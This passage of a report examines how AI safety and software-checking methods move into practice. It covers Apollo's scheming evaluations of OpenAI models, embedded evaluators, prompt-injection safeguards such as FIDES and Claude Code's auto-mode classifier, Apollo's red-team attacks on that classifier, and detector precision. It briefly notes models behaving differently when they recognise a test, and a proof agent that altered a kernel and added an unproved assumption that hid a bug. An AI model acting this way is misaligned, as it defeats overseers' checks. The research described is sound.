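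Apollo also assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage before OpenAI released it in July 2026. In November, the two organisations announced that six people from Apollo would work inside OpenAI for four months. They planned to investigate whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

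OpenAI and Apollo's collaboration has clearly got as far as trying methods on OpenAI's own models. The published results don't show whether OpenAI has made the anti-scheming training a regular part of building its products, or whether it has changed a release because of a bad result from Apollo.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the findings on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of how often models invent facts, so they made few errors but often gave no help. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more errors. The Claude models were somewhat easier to trick into ignoring their safety rules than o3 and o4-mini.

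Anthropic used long simulated conversations to test models in difficult or high-stakes situations. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned in these tests than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4, so at least in this comparison, a company's tests didn't automatically favour its own product.

The exercise had an advantage over a company's tests of its own models because a rival's tests draw on different experience. Developers tend to look for faults they already know about, and may have trained their latest model to avoid those faults. Anthropic similarly said that there are too many ways to design such scenarios for one team to explore them all.

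For the same reason, the scores are a poor basis for ranking the two companies. OpenAI's models may have done well on some of OpenAI's tests because its staff had been using those tests to improve the models. The exercise also couldn't have stopped a launch, since customers were already using the models. Testing each other's models before release would be more useful for safety, but each company would have to show an unfinished product to a direct competitor.

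### Access before release in late 2026

Outside evaluators gained deeper access during the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic first pledged to give independent evaluators the same level of access as employees, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge on 12 September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started receiving "employee-like" access. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

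OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules for a secure workplace at the company, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The projects are fairly narrow. For example, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

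NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion but welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI set it up voluntarily. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion. Neither Apollo's four-month project nor Transluce's six-week project could have ended by then, so it was too early to judge either by its results.

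Government access to new models was less settled. Forkast reported that the US government cleared GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, under a voluntary scheme that gives the government models before release, and that the model went on sale 13 days later. In September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from the two companies. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model twice in a month. These reports concerned particular models, and the institute may well get to test others, but they show that voluntary access can change quickly.

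### Closeness and independence

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external evaluators should work inside the company. Evaluators who see only the final model, shortly before its release, may arrive too late, because the company could have been using a dangerous version internally for some time. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and evaluators cannot check those by testing the model alone. If a model recognises a test and behaves differently, evaluators also need other evidence to interpret its answers. The experience at ABB and Danaher supports working inside companies more generally, because the researchers there learned what staff needed by spending time with them.

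The argument for keeping a distance is mostly that working closely with a company gives it some control over its evaluators. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to come back has a reason to soften a criticism or save it for a private meeting. Evaluators who share an office with the developers may also come to see a risk the way the developers do. Both effects can occur without anyone being dishonest, and both would be hard to detect in a finished report.

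Researchers who work with companies may not be free to publish everything they find. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Certus had a milder arrangement, in which Simula and its partners reviewed results together before publication. Some vetting is reasonable, because a report might reveal a security weakness or a trade secret. But readers can't tell whether a company removed a detail because it was dangerous or merely because it was embarrassing.

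Companies and evaluators have proposed partial remedies. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who own shares in the company they assess. OpenAI's rules include "cool off" periods, and the company has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo's complaint in December suggests that evaluators can object to their terms while still working inside a company, although an objection about access does not replace a finding about the model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions.

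People may also distrust evaluators who keep their distance from the companies. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Such ties don't make a test result wrong, but they give critics a reason to want evaluators from several backgrounds.

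The conflict is much weaker when researchers are only helping to build a method. ABB's doctoral student didn't need to be independent, because nobody relied on him to judge whether the robots were safe. Apollo has done both kinds of work for OpenAI. It helped study training meant to prevent scheming, and it now assesses whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their developers. If OpenAI uses that training in its products, Apollo will partly be checking an approach it helped develop. Its experience probably makes it better at finding problems, but it also has more to lose if the approach turns out badly, so OpenAI has good reason to use other assessors as well.

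The published rules aren't enough to show whether evaluators are free to criticise the companies that give them access. Better evidence would come from cases in which an evaluator publishes a seriously damaging finding and then asks for access to the next model.

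## What researchers study and what companies let them see

Few safety researchers get to work inside an AI company, as people from Apollo and METR have. The rest choose their questions from outside, using published papers, public products and what they hear from people in the industry. A method can fail before anyone builds it because no company has the problem it solves. It can also fail because the researcher guessed wrong about working conditions and designed it around documents, data or access that engineers don't have.

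### How practitioners rate software research

A common complaint about academic software research is that practitioners find it irrelevant. Lo, Nagappan and Zimmermann (2015), in *How Practitioners Perceive the Relevance of Software Engineering Research*, tested this at Microsoft. They summarized 571 papers from five years of leading conferences in a few sentences each and invited 3,000 randomly chosen technical employees to rate them. Each person received 40 summaries and could rate an idea essential, worthwhile, unimportant or unwise, or say they didn't understand it. The 512 people who replied gave 17,913 ratings.

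Of the ratings from people who understood the summary, 71% were "essential" or "worthwhile", including 20% "essential", and only 3.4% were "unwise". The researchers left out the "I don't understand" answers, which made up about 15% of the total. Counting them as failures would lower the 71% to about 60%. Carver, Dieste and colleagues (2016), in *How practitioners perceive the relevance of ESEM research*, also found that papers from another conference were generally relevant to practitioners, although Lo and Zimmermann worked on that study too.

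If researchers mostly chose questions that companies don't have, the ratings should have been much worse. But respondents could call an idea worthwhile without committing to use it. The summaries left out most of what an adopter would need to know, such as the work of installing a tool, and Lo and colleagues deliberately didn't ask whether respondents would adopt the ideas. Managers and the most experienced quarter of staff, who probably had more say in such decisions, also gave favourable ratings less often (68% and 64%, respectively). The survey covered one company, and two of the three researchers worked in its research division. It is good evidence against the claim that most software research is irrelevant, and it suggests that many methods fail at a later step, but it can't show how many of the ideas would have succeeded in a pilot.

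Citations were a poor guide to relevance here, as they were to patents in Kotti and colleagues' study. For the two oldest conferences in the sample, the correlation between a paper's citations and its share of "essential" ratings was −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. Practitioners favoured a technique that detects leaks in a program and shows developers where to fix them, while academics more often cited a study of whether historical records of bug fixes are representative.

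The researchers also asked people why they had rated an idea unwise, and 173 answered. Some saw no need for the tool, couldn't see how anyone would act on the findings, or thought a different solution or problem mattered more. Others expected the costs to exceed the benefits, feared side effects, or distrusted the underlying technology. The remaining objections concerned working conditions that an outsider could easily miss. One respondent complained that a technique relied on requirements and design documents that most software projects no longer have. Several doubted that a method would work on systems as large as theirs. The researchers asked for reasons only for these harshest ratings, not for the "unimportant" ratings, which made up roughly a quarter of the total.

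Academic publishing may make such mistakes more likely. *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"* (2026) reviews a survey about the future of software engineering research. One respondent said that too much focus on rigour and big samples made it harder to connect with practitioners. Many more said that the field neglects replication in favour of novelty. That is unfortunate for transfer, since practitioners in the survey Pfleeger recounts particularly valued replicated experiments.

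### What AI safety papers cover

For AI safety, the evidence on relevance is less direct because it comes from counting papers. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (models that produce text, images and other content) from five large AI companies and six US universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "testing", then used an OpenAI model to discard papers that weren't about safety or reliability. A language model sorted the remaining 1,178 into eight categories, again from titles and abstracts.

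The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and about testing and evaluation, largely before release. Strauss and colleagues also searched the whole collection for high-stakes subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright, and found these in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers (67 of 1,527 and 217 of 3,578, with credit for joint papers divided among the institutions). Only six company papers dealt with persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour. Only four papers in the collection addressed moderation and filtering, although filters are among the easiest safety methods to add to a product.

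The 4% and 6% are shares of all generative AI papers, most of which are unrelated to safety. Based on the proportion of papers on each subject that Strauss and colleagues classed as safety research, these subjects make up roughly a sixth of the safety papers. The searches were also narrow. The listed terms for medicine were "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so they could easily miss a study of chatbots giving patients bad advice. And because the researchers defined alignment as work before release, they counted some papers on sycophancy as pre-release research, even though sycophancy affects people using finished products.

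Even so, the gap is probably real. When Strauss and colleagues had two AI models examine the testing papers more closely, only about 15% to 35% dealt substantively with products in use. The share was about the same for companies and universities, and universities published only slightly more on high-stakes subjects, though they have no product to protect. This makes it harder to blame companies' incentives alone. The researchers' explanations include commercial incentives, a preoccupation with existential risk (the possibility that AI causes a catastrophe for all of humanity), and a lack of data. The lack of data fits the universities better, because a researcher there can test a public model but can't see what millions of people have done with it.

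In an earlier count, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to identify the research that companies have little reason to do. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, they sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about better ways to train models on human feedback, which also makes products more useful, and 19 were about interpretability. Delaney and colleagues then considered whether reputation, regulation or usefulness would lead companies to do more research of each kind.

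Delaney and colleagues expected little change for three neglected approaches. The first is creating simple examples of deceptive or otherwise misbehaving models on which to test remedies (one paper). The second is studying the risks when AI systems interact with each other (no papers), and the third is designing systems that are safe from the start, for instance with formal proofs (two papers). These were judgements about incentives in 2024, and companies may have done unpublished work on any of the three. Delaney and colleagues looked at incentives partly because a count of papers misses such work.

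### Safeguards for agents, in papers and in products

Comparing papers with products tests more directly whether researchers study what companies use. AI agents act on a user's behalf, for example by running commands, editing files or browsing the web. One danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, compared 59 papers with 21 agent products as of April 2026 and counted five kinds of safeguard.

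| Safeguard | How it works | Papers | Products (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | A person sets which files, tools or networks the agent can reach | 4 | 16 |
| Approval | The user accepts or rejects individual actions | 5 | 15 |
| Written policies | A person writes rules for what the agent may do | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labels | Labels mark data as untrusted or private, and software restricts what the agent can do with it | 8 | 0 |
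| Intent checks | Software compares the agent's actions with what the user asked for | 5 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers neglect the safeguards companies use in favour of ones companies don't use. They think product teams have learned from experience that people are a more reliable safeguard than any automated alternative. The counts only partly support the claimed mismatch between research and practice, because written policies are the most studied safeguard and two thirds of the products have them.

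The methods that no product used were also very new. All 13 papers on trust labels and intent checks date from 2024 or later, and 11 from 2025 or 2026. The successful technologies that Redwine and Riddle studied took 17 years on average to be ready for wide use, so if products don't use a method after a year or two, that is weak evidence that companies don't want it.

The zeros also depend on what Wang and colleagues could see in public documentation. A company can run an intent check without its users noticing. They knew Salesforce used data labels inside its agent platform but didn't count them, because users can't see the labels.

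Microsoft has released one of the methods since April. In May 2026 it added FIDES, the subject of one of the eight papers on trust labels, to Agent Framework, one of the 21 products. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports for a software project. An attacker submits a report with a hidden instruction to open a file of secrets and post the contents in a public comment. FIDES labels the report untrusted and the file private. Once the agent has opened the file, the software blocks any attempt to post publicly, or asks a person to decide. This works even if the model follows the hidden instruction, because the model doesn't control whether the rule applies.

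FIDES is optional and experimental. Developers have to label their data sources, and the software treats any source they forget as trusted. Once the agent has read something untrusted, the restrictions normally last for the rest of the task, which could block harmless work. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes another experimental version in GitHub Copilot CLI, also one of the 21. This version doesn't yet cover every tool. Microsoft has tried the method on real products, but its availability doesn't show that customers use it regularly.

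Google had announced something close to an intent check before Wang and colleagues finished their count across 21 products, which didn't include Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model that blocks any agent action that doesn't serve the user's stated goal. This model receives a description of the action but none of the web page, so an attacker can't easily manipulate it through the page. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes the same checker as part of Chrome's auto browse feature.

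Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was one of the 21. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an optional mode in which a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, reviews each action in place of the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several subscription plans would use this mode by default from 14 August. The classifier mostly looks for destructive actions and leaks, but it is also a partial intent check because it checks whether actions match what the user intended.

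Anthropic's results cast doubt on the idea that companies rely on people because people are more reliable. Claude Code users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. In an experiment, a research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and testers who aren't working on their own code have less reason to be careful. But even if real users rejected dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

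So far, the evidence fits the explanation that new methods need time better than the conclusion that companies don't want them. The products still leave some decisions to people. Chrome's agent pauses before a purchase, and Claude Code goes back to manual approval if the classifier keeps blocking it. Wang and colleagues also recommend combining automated filters with human judgement.

Two of these safeguards draw on the companies' own research. Microsoft's researchers developed FIDES, and Parker says CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design from another of the eight papers, partly inspired Chrome's checker. These cases fit the explanation that outsiders' methods fail to reach practice because outsiders lack access, though two cases can't establish a pattern.

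### What outsiders lack, and why

Only Anthropic had the records needed to calculate that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. A university group could have spent a year improving the wording of these requests without knowing how rarely users refuse them.

Strauss and colleagues list information that companies don't share: records of how people use the products, reports of safety incidents, the data and methods used in fine-tuning, and the results of internal evaluations. Outside researchers have to rely on press reports of incidents and small public collections of conversations. They also can't examine the weights or internal computation of most leading commercial models, which rules out much interpretability research.

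Companies that buy AI may also lack access to its internals. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure such as power grids, observe that research often assumes transparent models and tests on systems that aren't in live use. Infrastructure operators have to keep their systems running and often can't see inside the AI products they depend on. They can't use a safeguard that requires such access, however well it performs in a study.

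Researchers may also lack legal protection. To test whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack, a researcher has to ask it for that help, which may break the company's terms of use. The company could close the researcher's account or even sue. Researchers without a lawyer may sensibly choose another question, and counting published papers won't show how many studies were avoided for this reason.

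Companies have several reasons to withhold information, some better than others. Conversations contain medical, financial and other personal details, and deleting names doesn't always hide who wrote them. Training methods are valuable to competitors, and Delaney and colleagues point out that attackers could use published details of safeguards to defeat them. These are reasons to control who sees the information and what they may do with it. Companies that fear liability, however, have a reason to show it to nobody, because usage records can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation. Strauss and colleagues consider secrecy an economically rational response to the threat of lawsuits and competition.

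### Remedies so far

Companies can partly remedy this by studying their own records and publishing the results, as Anthropic did with its approval rates. These studies can answer questions that outsiders can't, but the company chooses the questions and outsiders can't repeat the calculation. The coverage may also be incomplete. Strauss and colleagues note that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations, covered people using its app but not businesses that built their own products on the model.

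Companies can also give an outsider access for one specific test. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions to see whether auto mode would catch them. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets of attacks, the share that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. This outside test led to a product change, which most published methods do not. The embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI offer broader access, but only to a few organisations.

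Bounty programmes are open to many more people. Google pays up to $20,000 for a demonstrated breach of the security boundaries around Chrome's agent, and has published guidelines on how outside researchers can test it. The programme does little for someone who wants to know whether a chatbot makes lonely users more dependent on it, since finding out would take usage records and probably months of observation.

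Strauss and colleagues propose a more general system of tiered access. Companies would provide privacy-protected records of how high-risk products behave and details of the model version behind them. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Legal safe harbours would protect companies that share records and researchers who test products. Strauss and colleagues report no trial of the scheme, though they argue that existing logging software would keep the extra effort small. That may be true of the software, but somebody would still have to vet the researchers and protect users' privacy.

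They compare it to the reports that US banks file on suspicious transactions. The law protects banks that report in good faith, but it also requires them to report. The published analyses, commissioned tests and bounties all depend on the company's consent.

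## Why tools that work in studies go unused by engineers

Engineers leave some methods unused even when they have access to them. Google and Facebook ran program-checking tools on their own code, with their own staff, and engineers at first ignored most of the warnings. The people who built these tools have published frank accounts of what went wrong before engineers started using them.

Static analysis finds faults in a program by examining its code without running it. For example, a tool might trace the possible paths through a piece of code and report any path on which the program locks some data and never unlocks it.

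### How false alarms cost a tool its users

*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) describes how academics turned a research tool into a commercial product, Coverity, from 2002 onwards. As researchers, they would run the tool over a few million lines of code, usually the Linux operating system, count the bugs and write a paper. The people reading the warnings had built the tool. Customers, who hadn't built it, typically labelled a warning false if it confused them.

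When more than about 30% of the warnings were false, people ignored the tool, and real faults got lost among the false warnings. As trust fell, users also dismissed complicated warnings that were correct, which lowered trust further. The company aimed for less than 20% false warnings and usually accepted missing some real bugs to get there. The first few warnings mattered most, and perhaps three false ones in a row could turn a customer against the product. These numbers come from years of sales visits, not an experiment, so 30% is a rule of thumb.

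Users dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. One programmer insisted that the C language lets a program write one position past the end of an array, which is a classic memory error. More sophisticated analysis made this problem worse, because users had to retrace its steps to believe the result. Coverity's tool could find concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time, but for many years the company left out these warnings because staff couldn't explain them to many users. The product was therefore behind the research version in some ways, and a study that only counted bugs would have rated the research version higher even though customers couldn't use it.

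*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) defines an "effective false positive" as any warning after which the developer takes no positive action, even if the fault is real. Google allows no effective false positives from checks that stop a program from being built, and up to 10% among comments that appear during code review, when a colleague reads a change before it goes in. Sadowski chose the 10% limit somewhat arbitrarily, but it seemed to suit developers and matched the cutoff at other companies.

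Google also enforces the limit. A developer can click "Not useful" on a warning, and a reviewer can click "Please fix". If the "Not useful" clicks for a check go above 10%, the team switches it off until its author improves it. In early 2018 there were more than 5,000 "Please fix" clicks a day and 250 "Not useful" clicks, or about 5% of the total. This figure probably makes the tools look slightly better than they are, since a developer can ignore a warning without clicking anything.

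### The same warnings at a different time

Engineers may leave a warning unfixed even when it is accurate. In 2006, Google began running a tool called FindBugs over its code every night and putting the results on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 of 9,473 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746 of them, but fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed. Many of the faults were real but not important enough to fix. The code had already been through tests and review, which had probably caught the worst faults. In a later survey, developers said 74% of the issues flagged while they were building a program were real problems, compared with 21% of those found in checked-in code.

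Facebook had a similar experience with Infer, a tool that grew out of academic research. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) reports that Infer at first ran nightly on the company's whole Android app. The team assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. Almost nobody acted on them, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false. The team then had Infer comment on each change during code review, and developers fixed over 70% of what it reported. Facebook put the fix rate at around 80% when it released Infer to the public.

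Developers can act on a bug report more easily during code review than long afterwards. Someone who gets a report about old code has to put down their current problem and recall another one, which takes time. It is also hard to find the right person to fix an old fault, since its author may have left the company. During code review, the author is already thinking about the code and expects criticism of it. Infer, Facebook's static analysis tool, has to be quick enough to report while the review is under way, and takes 15 minutes on average.

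Infer's accuracy can't explain the increase, because the analysis and its error rate stayed the same. But the faults being reported changed along with the timing. The nightly list covered the whole app, while the comments in code review normally covered only faults that the new code change had introduced. Developers may reasonably care less about an old fault that has never caused trouble. Thirty issues is a small sample, though chance is very unlikely to produce a jump from almost nothing to 70%. The comparison is good evidence for reporting new faults during review, but it doesn't show how many old faults developers would have fixed if they had seen the list at a better time.

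For some checks, Google dealt with old faults another way. Its engineers generated a fix for every existing fault and sent each fix to the team that owned the code. Once the old faults were gone, they set the check to block any program that contained a new one. This works only where a tool never blocks correct code and, ideally, can write the fix itself, so it can't be used for many serious faults.

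Engineers sometimes need a tool before researchers plan to release it. Facebook researchers had been working for ten months on a way to prove that code was free of certain concurrency errors, and planned to launch it a year later. Engineers who were about to restructure part of the Android app heard about the project and needed help sooner. The researchers gave up on proving the absence of errors and built a faster tool that reported likely ones, which was theoretically weaker but ready when the engineers needed it.

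### Upkeep, and managers who prefer a worse tool

Bessey and colleagues had expected that a tool able to handle large amounts of real code would need little more than attractive packaging. Their first version relied on make, a common program for building software, and they lost a potential customer that used something else. Companies also used compilers (the programs that translate code for the machine) that accepted code the language standard forbids. Their company, Coverity, had some of its best engineers working full time on these variations, and the work was never finished. It even bought obsolete compilers on eBay to work out what customers' code meant.

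Improvements to Coverity's tool also caused trouble. One customer had fixed about 1,200 of some 2,400 reported errors when it installed a newer version, which reported 3,600. The manager was furious, because his team's work seemed to have vanished and because the old version had missed so much. Some companies would never upgrade just before a release, when better results would have been most useful. The company tried to keep the change in results below 5% from one version to the next, which ruled out some promising techniques.

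A manager whose bonus depends on reducing the number of problems found has a reason to prefer a less thorough tool. AI companies could easily have the same problem with evaluations, since a better test may make a new model look worse than its predecessor.

### Why industry resisted formal verification

Formal verification goes further than static analysis. Its users write a specification, a precise statement of what a system should do, and prove mathematically that the design or code meets it. The proof covers every input the specification allows, not just the ones somebody tried in testing.

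Proving software correct used to take a great deal of work. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the central program that controls a computer's memory and processes. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code and about 165,000 lines of proof, or 19 lines of proof for each line of code. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) puts the work at about 22 person-years. When the seL4 team later added one feature, updating the proof took around another person-year, which would be unworkable for a company that changes its product every week.

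More automatic tools have a different weakness, which is brittleness. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, has used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Donaldson reports that small, apparently unrelated edits could make the verifier reject code it had previously accepted. The code might still be correct, but an engineer had to find out why the proof had failed. On one large project, the problem grew with the code until it delayed releases.

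*Formal Methods* (Huisman, Gurov and Malkis, 2020) adds several obstacles that have little to do with mathematics. Writing the specification may take about 30% of a project's time before coding starts. There are no good general figures on the return to a company, so managers have to give up production now without knowing what they will gain later. Most of the tools are research prototypes that nobody maintains professionally, and many programmers have never taken a relevant course. Many of the successes also depended on one determined academic who adapted the tool to a particular partner. Aviation did better, partly because its safety standards accept formal methods as part of certification.

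### Where it paid off at Amazon

*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) reported that seven teams had used the specification language TLA+ on ten large systems. The engineers checked designs rather than finished code. They described in TLA+ how a system should behave and what could go wrong, such as a lost message or a failed disk. A program called a model checker then worked through every possible order of events in a limited version of the system. This is weaker than a proof that covers systems of any size, but it takes much less work.

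The best example is DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. The engineer who had designed its copying mechanism learned TLA+ and wrote the specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker found a bug that could lose data, but only after at least 35 steps in a particular order. Design reviews, code reviews and extensive tests had missed it. Amazon handles so many requests that its engineers had seen equally unlikely sequences happen in practice.

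Newcombe did not consider formal methods at first, because of the common view that they suit only tiny problems. He then struggled to interest colleagues, who had almost no spare time for the methods until a project needed them. When he and others presented TLA+ to Amazon's engineers, they avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof", and called the talk "Debugging Designs", after a problem the engineers already knew they had.

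Ten years later, Brooker and Desai (2025) were less optimistic in *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* about how easily engineers learn TLA+. The earlier article had reported that people at all levels got useful results within two to three weeks. But as use spread, many engineers struggled with a language that looks more like mathematics than code. The first users were probably keener than average, since some had taught themselves in the evenings and at weekends. AWS turned to P, a language in which engineers describe a system as a set of machines that send each other messages, much as they already think about their software.

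Several of the benefits were improvements in performance rather than fault prevention. The team behind Aurora, another database, used a formal model to find a way to cut the messages needed to confirm a transaction from two round trips to one and a half. A proof let engineers use a faster version of a common encryption method on one of Amazon's processors, raising the method's throughput by up to 94%. These gains help explain why Amazon kept paying for the work.

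AWS uses full proofs only in a few critical places, such as the boundary that keeps one customer's program from interfering with the machine it shares with others. Elsewhere it uses methods that take less effort, including random tests and simulated failures. In 2015, its engineers couldn't tell whether the finished code matched the verified design. PObserve, a newer tool, partly solves this problem by comparing logs from running systems with the specification. Brooker and Desai still listed the steep learning curve and the academic nature of many tools as barriers, and expected AI to help.

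### When AI writes the proofs

Verified software is rare partly because people have had to write the proofs by hand, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026). This changed quickly, and Donaldson saw a step change in the leading models of late 2025. Proofs suit these models because a separate program that contains no AI can check each one. If a model invents a false argument, the checker rejects it, and the mistake wastes only some computing time.

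In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) at MIT used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days, including building the proof framework, and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, ten of them in the kernel. If the two researchers did nothing else during that time, they spent a little over half a person-year on it, compared with 22 person-years for seL4. The difference is much too large to dismiss, although the comparison is rough because the two proofs cover different properties and the MIT team could build on years of earlier work.

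Maintaining the proofs also became easier. Each time the researchers changed the kernel, an agent repaired all the affected proofs within several hours. The development is about 1.6 million lines long, more than any human team would want to maintain, but nobody has to read most of it.

The researchers still had a lot of work to do, including writing instructions for the agents that totaled about three times the length of their paper. Agents were poor at finding useful abstractions and sometimes spent days adding detail without getting closer to a proof. One agent altered the kernel and added an unproved assumption, which would have hidden a real bug.

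*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports similar savings at secunet, a German security company. An encryption component took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable one. The supervision took about one-fortieth of the developer's time, or one-twentieth after counting the extra review and preparation. This is a single comparison, and the proof showed only that the component was free of certain runtime errors, not that it computed the right answer.

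A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so it can miss errors when the specification is incomplete or wrong. AI has not solved that problem. In Philipp's project, an agent swapped two values in the calculation of a secret key for SSH, a protocol for secure connections. Every proof succeeded because nobody had specified the order of the values. The connection seemed to work until an independent SSH program received the first encrypted message and couldn't read it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich discovered late in their project that a theorem about recovering files after a crash proved nothing useful, because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. The agents had recorded this assumption in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full.

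If companies avoided formal verification mainly because proofs were expensive, more of them should now adopt it without any new law or customer demand. It is too early to tell. One of these projects verified a teaching system, and several parts of the other are prototypes. Someone still has to decide what the software should do and write it down correctly, and that work may now be the main cost.

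### A good detector of rare behaviour is mostly wrong

AI companies can put a detector on a model's replies in much the same way that Google puts a checker on code. Suppose a detector looks for replies that endorse a user's mistaken medical belief. It catches 95% of the bad replies and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. (The numbers are invented, but they would look good in a paper.)

Researchers often test such a detector on a set in which half the replies are bad. Out of 10,000 replies, it would catch 4,750 of the 5,000 bad ones and flag 50 of the 5,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, would be 4,750 out of 4,800, or about 99%.

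Real use is different because most replies are harmless. If *p* is the share of replies that are bad, the precision is 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)). Only *p* changes between the rows below.

| Bad replies per million | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

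In the last row, where 10 replies per 100,000 are bad, more than 99% of the detector's alarms are false. Coverity's customers lost faith when about 30% of its warnings were false, and Google's limit is 10%. The detector's 1% is a share of harmless replies, while Google's 10% is a share of warnings, so the detector sounds much stricter than it is.

To meet the 10% limit, the detector could raise at most 10 false alarms alongside the 95 correct ones. That means flagging only about one harmless reply in 100,000, a thousand times fewer than it does now. To be 95% confident that the rate was this low, the company would need to test the detector on about 300,000 harmless replies without a single false alarm.

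A second check on the flagged replies is more realistic. It would have to dismiss all but 10 of the 9,999 false alarms, or 99.9% of them, and still keep nearly all the correct ones. If the company used a second detector with the same error rates, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 90 correct alarms and 100 false ones would remain, for a precision of 47%. A third independent detector would raise precision to about 99%, but the three together would miss 14 of the 100 bad replies.

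In practice, the mistakes wouldn't be independent. If one detector wrongly flags a harmless reply, perhaps because the reply quotes a false belief to correct it, another may well do the same. If the second detector repeated just a tenth of the first one's false alarms, about 1,000 would remain and precision would be 8%. The second check should therefore work differently from the first, for instance by looking up the medical claim instead of judging the reply's wording.

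People could also do the second check. At two minutes per alarm, they would need about 336 hours for each million replies, or three and a half hours for each bad reply found. That may be worth it for very serious behaviour. Similarly, security experts at Facebook sort the alarms from Zoncolan, a tool that looks for security faults, and pass on only the important ones to product engineers. Distefano and colleagues say that Facebook tolerates more false alarms for security faults because a missed one could expose users' private data. They report that staff acted on over 80% of Zoncolan's reports and that it found 43.3% of the severe security bugs.

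Low precision also matters less when a false alarm has only minor consequences, as with misuse filters that pass a question to a weaker model. Diverting 1% of harmless requests this way is an annoyance, but a detector that sends 10,000 reports to a busy team will probably go unused, as Google's dashboard did.

### Where a model differs from a program

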